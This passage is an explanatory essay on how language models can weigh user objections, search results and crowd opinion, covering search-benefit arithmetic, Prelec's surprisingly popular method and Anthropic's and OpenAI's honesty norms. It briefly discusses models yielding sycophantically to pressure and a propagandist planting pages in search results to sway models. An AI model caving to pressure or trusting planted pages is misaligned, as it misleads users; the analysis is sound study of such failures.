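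$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{r},$$

which is below 1 only if $r > p$. A less reliable source can't change which answer is the better bet. A more reliable one raises accuracy by $r - p$, so it takes on average $1/(r-p)$ searches to prevent one error.

If half of the people who claim to be pharmacists are genuine and the pharmacist's objection has a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, a model that started 97% sure of its dose should now be about 85% sure. If the official prescribing information is right 99% of the time, following it prevents one wrong dose in about every seven searches, which plainly justifies searching. For a model still 97% sure after a bare "Are you sure?", the same source prevents one error in 50 searches. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but probably not for trivia.

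The calculation also shows that a system's decision to search should depend on how reliable the available source is, how much harm an error would do and whether the fact could have changed, as well as on how uncertain the model is.

The relevant measure is the source's reliability in disputes of this kind, which can be much lower than its overall reliability. Another page that copied the figure for healthy kidneys would only reinforce the model's error. The search helps only if it reaches a source that could have contradicted the model's answer, such as the kidney disease section of the prescribing information.

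A propagandist may also do better by getting a page into a model's search results than by arguing with it, since the models in Li and colleagues' study resisted wrong claims less when they came from a document than when they came from a user. A model should therefore search in neutral terms, because a query in the user's own wording will probably favour pages that share the user's view. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, mentions that the company might provide separate guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability.

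A search adds almost nothing in the Moon case. It is by far the best remedy in the recent-event case, once reliable outlets have had time to report the resignation. During the first hour, the model may find only rumours and should say so. For the disease, a search can find the researcher's papers and show whether other groups have reproduced her results, but it cannot settle a question that experts in the field have not settled.

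### Correcting for expected popularity

A majority can be wrong because most people know the same familiar fact and only a few know the one that matters. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the answer those few would give without identifying them. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

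Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this expect to be outnumbered, since they can see why others would say yes. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. As a result, "no" gets a larger share of the answers than the group predicts on average. According to RetailWire, McCoy said in an interview that a third of a group of MIT students gave the right answer, while the group had predicted 23%.

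The theory behind the method involves two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People know these rates but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% say yes. This is below all the predictions, so the method selects "no" even though most people reject it.

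Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence can't do this alone. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. The table gives the figures for an idealised crowd that reasons by Bayes' theorem.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
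| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who will say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, but the right answers differ. Any rule that uses only how many people hold a view and how sure they are must therefore get one of the questions wrong. A rule based on a model's answer probability has the same problem, because that probability reflects at best the same kind of information. The two cases differ in what people know about each other's opinions.

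The method also worked with real people, though less well. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on the capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The artworks show how the method protects a correct minority. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once for each person. The method accepted a high price when about 25% of the panel voted for it.

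Tests with language models have been less encouraging. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) used correlations between models' answers to predict how many votes each answer would get from a panel of models, then chose the answer that most exceeded its prediction. In the setting it tested, the method did no better than a majority vote. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used a variant to combine three models' marks for student work, but treated the results as exploratory because the variant departs from the original method. A likely obstacle is that the method needs some panel members to have information that the others lack, which may be rare among models trained on much of the same text.

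A developer could also ask a single model both what is true and what most people would say. A model that names Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania and predicts that most people will say Philadelphia has identified a popular error. This method seems worth trying on common misconceptions. But both answers come from the same training text, so comparing them can't supply knowledge that the text lacks.

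The method could wrongly select the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of people believe the claim, while the average prediction is 4%. The claim is then more popular than predicted, so the method would select it. The theory assumes that people's views reflect evidence and that they predict others' views sensibly. Believers in a conspiracy theory may break the first assumption, and people who rarely meet them may break the second. Prelec and colleagues also warn that a respondent could help an answer win by deliberately predicting little support for it, and they suggest a scoring system that rewards honest predictions.

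In the minority-theory case, the method could be useful if someone polled specialists who had seen the new data. It would be less useful for a dose, which can be looked up in a reference book. It would fail for yesterday's resignation if none of the respondents had heard the news, because it can only reveal information that someone on the panel has.

### Stating the view, the dissent and the date

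The rules so far help a model decide which answer to give. A model can also make its answer more informative by separating what it believes from what it reports about other people's beliefs. "Most papers name this cause" can be true even if the papers are wrong, and a model that has only read the papers is often in a much better position to say that than to say "This is the cause."

The researcher would then learn that most published work supports the common explanation, that a few groups report data that point to a different one, and that the model's information ends on a certain date. If the model also rates the common explanation as more likely, the answer can include that judgment and the reasons for it. She would then know what she has to refute, and other readers would learn that a rival theory exists. The pharmacist would get the figure with a description of the patients it applies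 to, which might reveal the mistake before she objected.

In the Moon case, the model can report that some people believe the landings were faked and still state that they happened. When asked who holds a political office, the model can date its information. "According to information up to June, the president is X" stays true after X resigns, so a user's news of the resignation adds to the answer without contradicting it.

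Models often misjudge when their knowledge ends, so the developer should supply the cutoff date. The three-part format also makes answers longer, and a survey of opinion would slow down a nurse who needs a dose quickly. The extra detail is most useful where the facts are disputed, likely to change or different for different patients.

Separating what a model believes from what it reports doesn't settle what it should believe, but developers have published norms on that question. Anthropic announced its constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, a model should match its confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and should disagree with experts when there is good reason. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers as dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. A model that followed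 this norm could not avoid the Moon dispute by saying that opinions differ.

The norm on official bodies would have let a model suggest antibiotics to ulcer patients before the American panel did. But under the same norm, a model that recalls facts better than it judges evidence, like the models in the climate report, might abandon a sound consensus for a bad argument. Official positions often rest on evidence that a model has not seen, so a well-calibrated model has to give them considerable weight.

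Because Claude talks with millions of people, Anthropic's constitution also says Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and avoid making everyone's opinions more alike. Claude may still say that some things are false. These norms are consistent with reporting a serious minority view alongside the model's own, but they don't specify how strong an objection must be before the model changes its answer.

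OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI had already made "Seek the truth together" a main heading and told models to express uncertainty and not to be sycophantic. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under the new version, models should be open about what they know and don't know and help users make their own decisions.

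The new version is particularly clear about when models may tailor answers to the user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that models should approach questions objectively. A user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what the user seems to want to hear. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has said she is a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless she asks for a partisan account.

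Both companies separate what a model writes on request from what it asserts as true. Anthropic doesn't count a persuasive essay as a lie, since the user and the model both know it might not express the model's view. A user could ask either company's model for the best case that the moon landings were faked. If the user instead insists that they were faked, neither company's norm gives the model a reason to agree.

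Anthropic's wording more explicitly permits a model to disagree with official consensus, while OpenAI's emphasis on objectivity applies more directly to users who want agreement. Neither does much to resolve the pharmacist's dispute, where it is hard to be objective and calibrated. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A better example would be a dose that is correct for most patients but wrong for the patient in question.

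Published norms are also only aims. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new version, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### The rules in the four cases

The rules can be combined, and some depend on others. A search is safer if the model can discount pages that only repeat a claim, and a dated answer makes it clearer when to search. Longer replies raised the correction rate in Lee's experiments and could help a model apply any of the rules. The table shows what each rule would probably do alone, with the threshold included for comparison.

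| Rule | Moon case | Pharmacist case | Minority-theory case | Recent-event case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any answer above 0.9 | Keeps the right answer | Repeats the wrong dose | Restates the common view whatever data she offers | Insists on the old leader |
| Give less weight to pressure and more to evidence | Keeps the right answer, unless the user supplies a forged document | Considers her reason, if the model separates it from her title | Considers the data she supplies | May dismiss true news as an unsupported claim |
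| Train on right and wrong claims | Keeps the right answer more often | Accepts her correction more often than after training only to resist | Depends on an answer key that doesn't exist yet | Cannot tell true news from a hoax |
| Look it up | Adds cost and almost no information | Settles the dose, if the source covers kidney disease | Finds the rival papers but no verdict | Settles the matter once reliable outlets report it |
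| Choose the surprisingly popular answer | May endorse the hoax if people underestimate its following | Needs a panel, when a reference book would do | May reveal an informed minority among specialists | Fails if the panel hasn't heard the news |
| State the view, the dissent and the date | States that the landings happened and that some people deny it | Shows which patients the figure covers | Gives both theories and the support for each | Says when its information ends |
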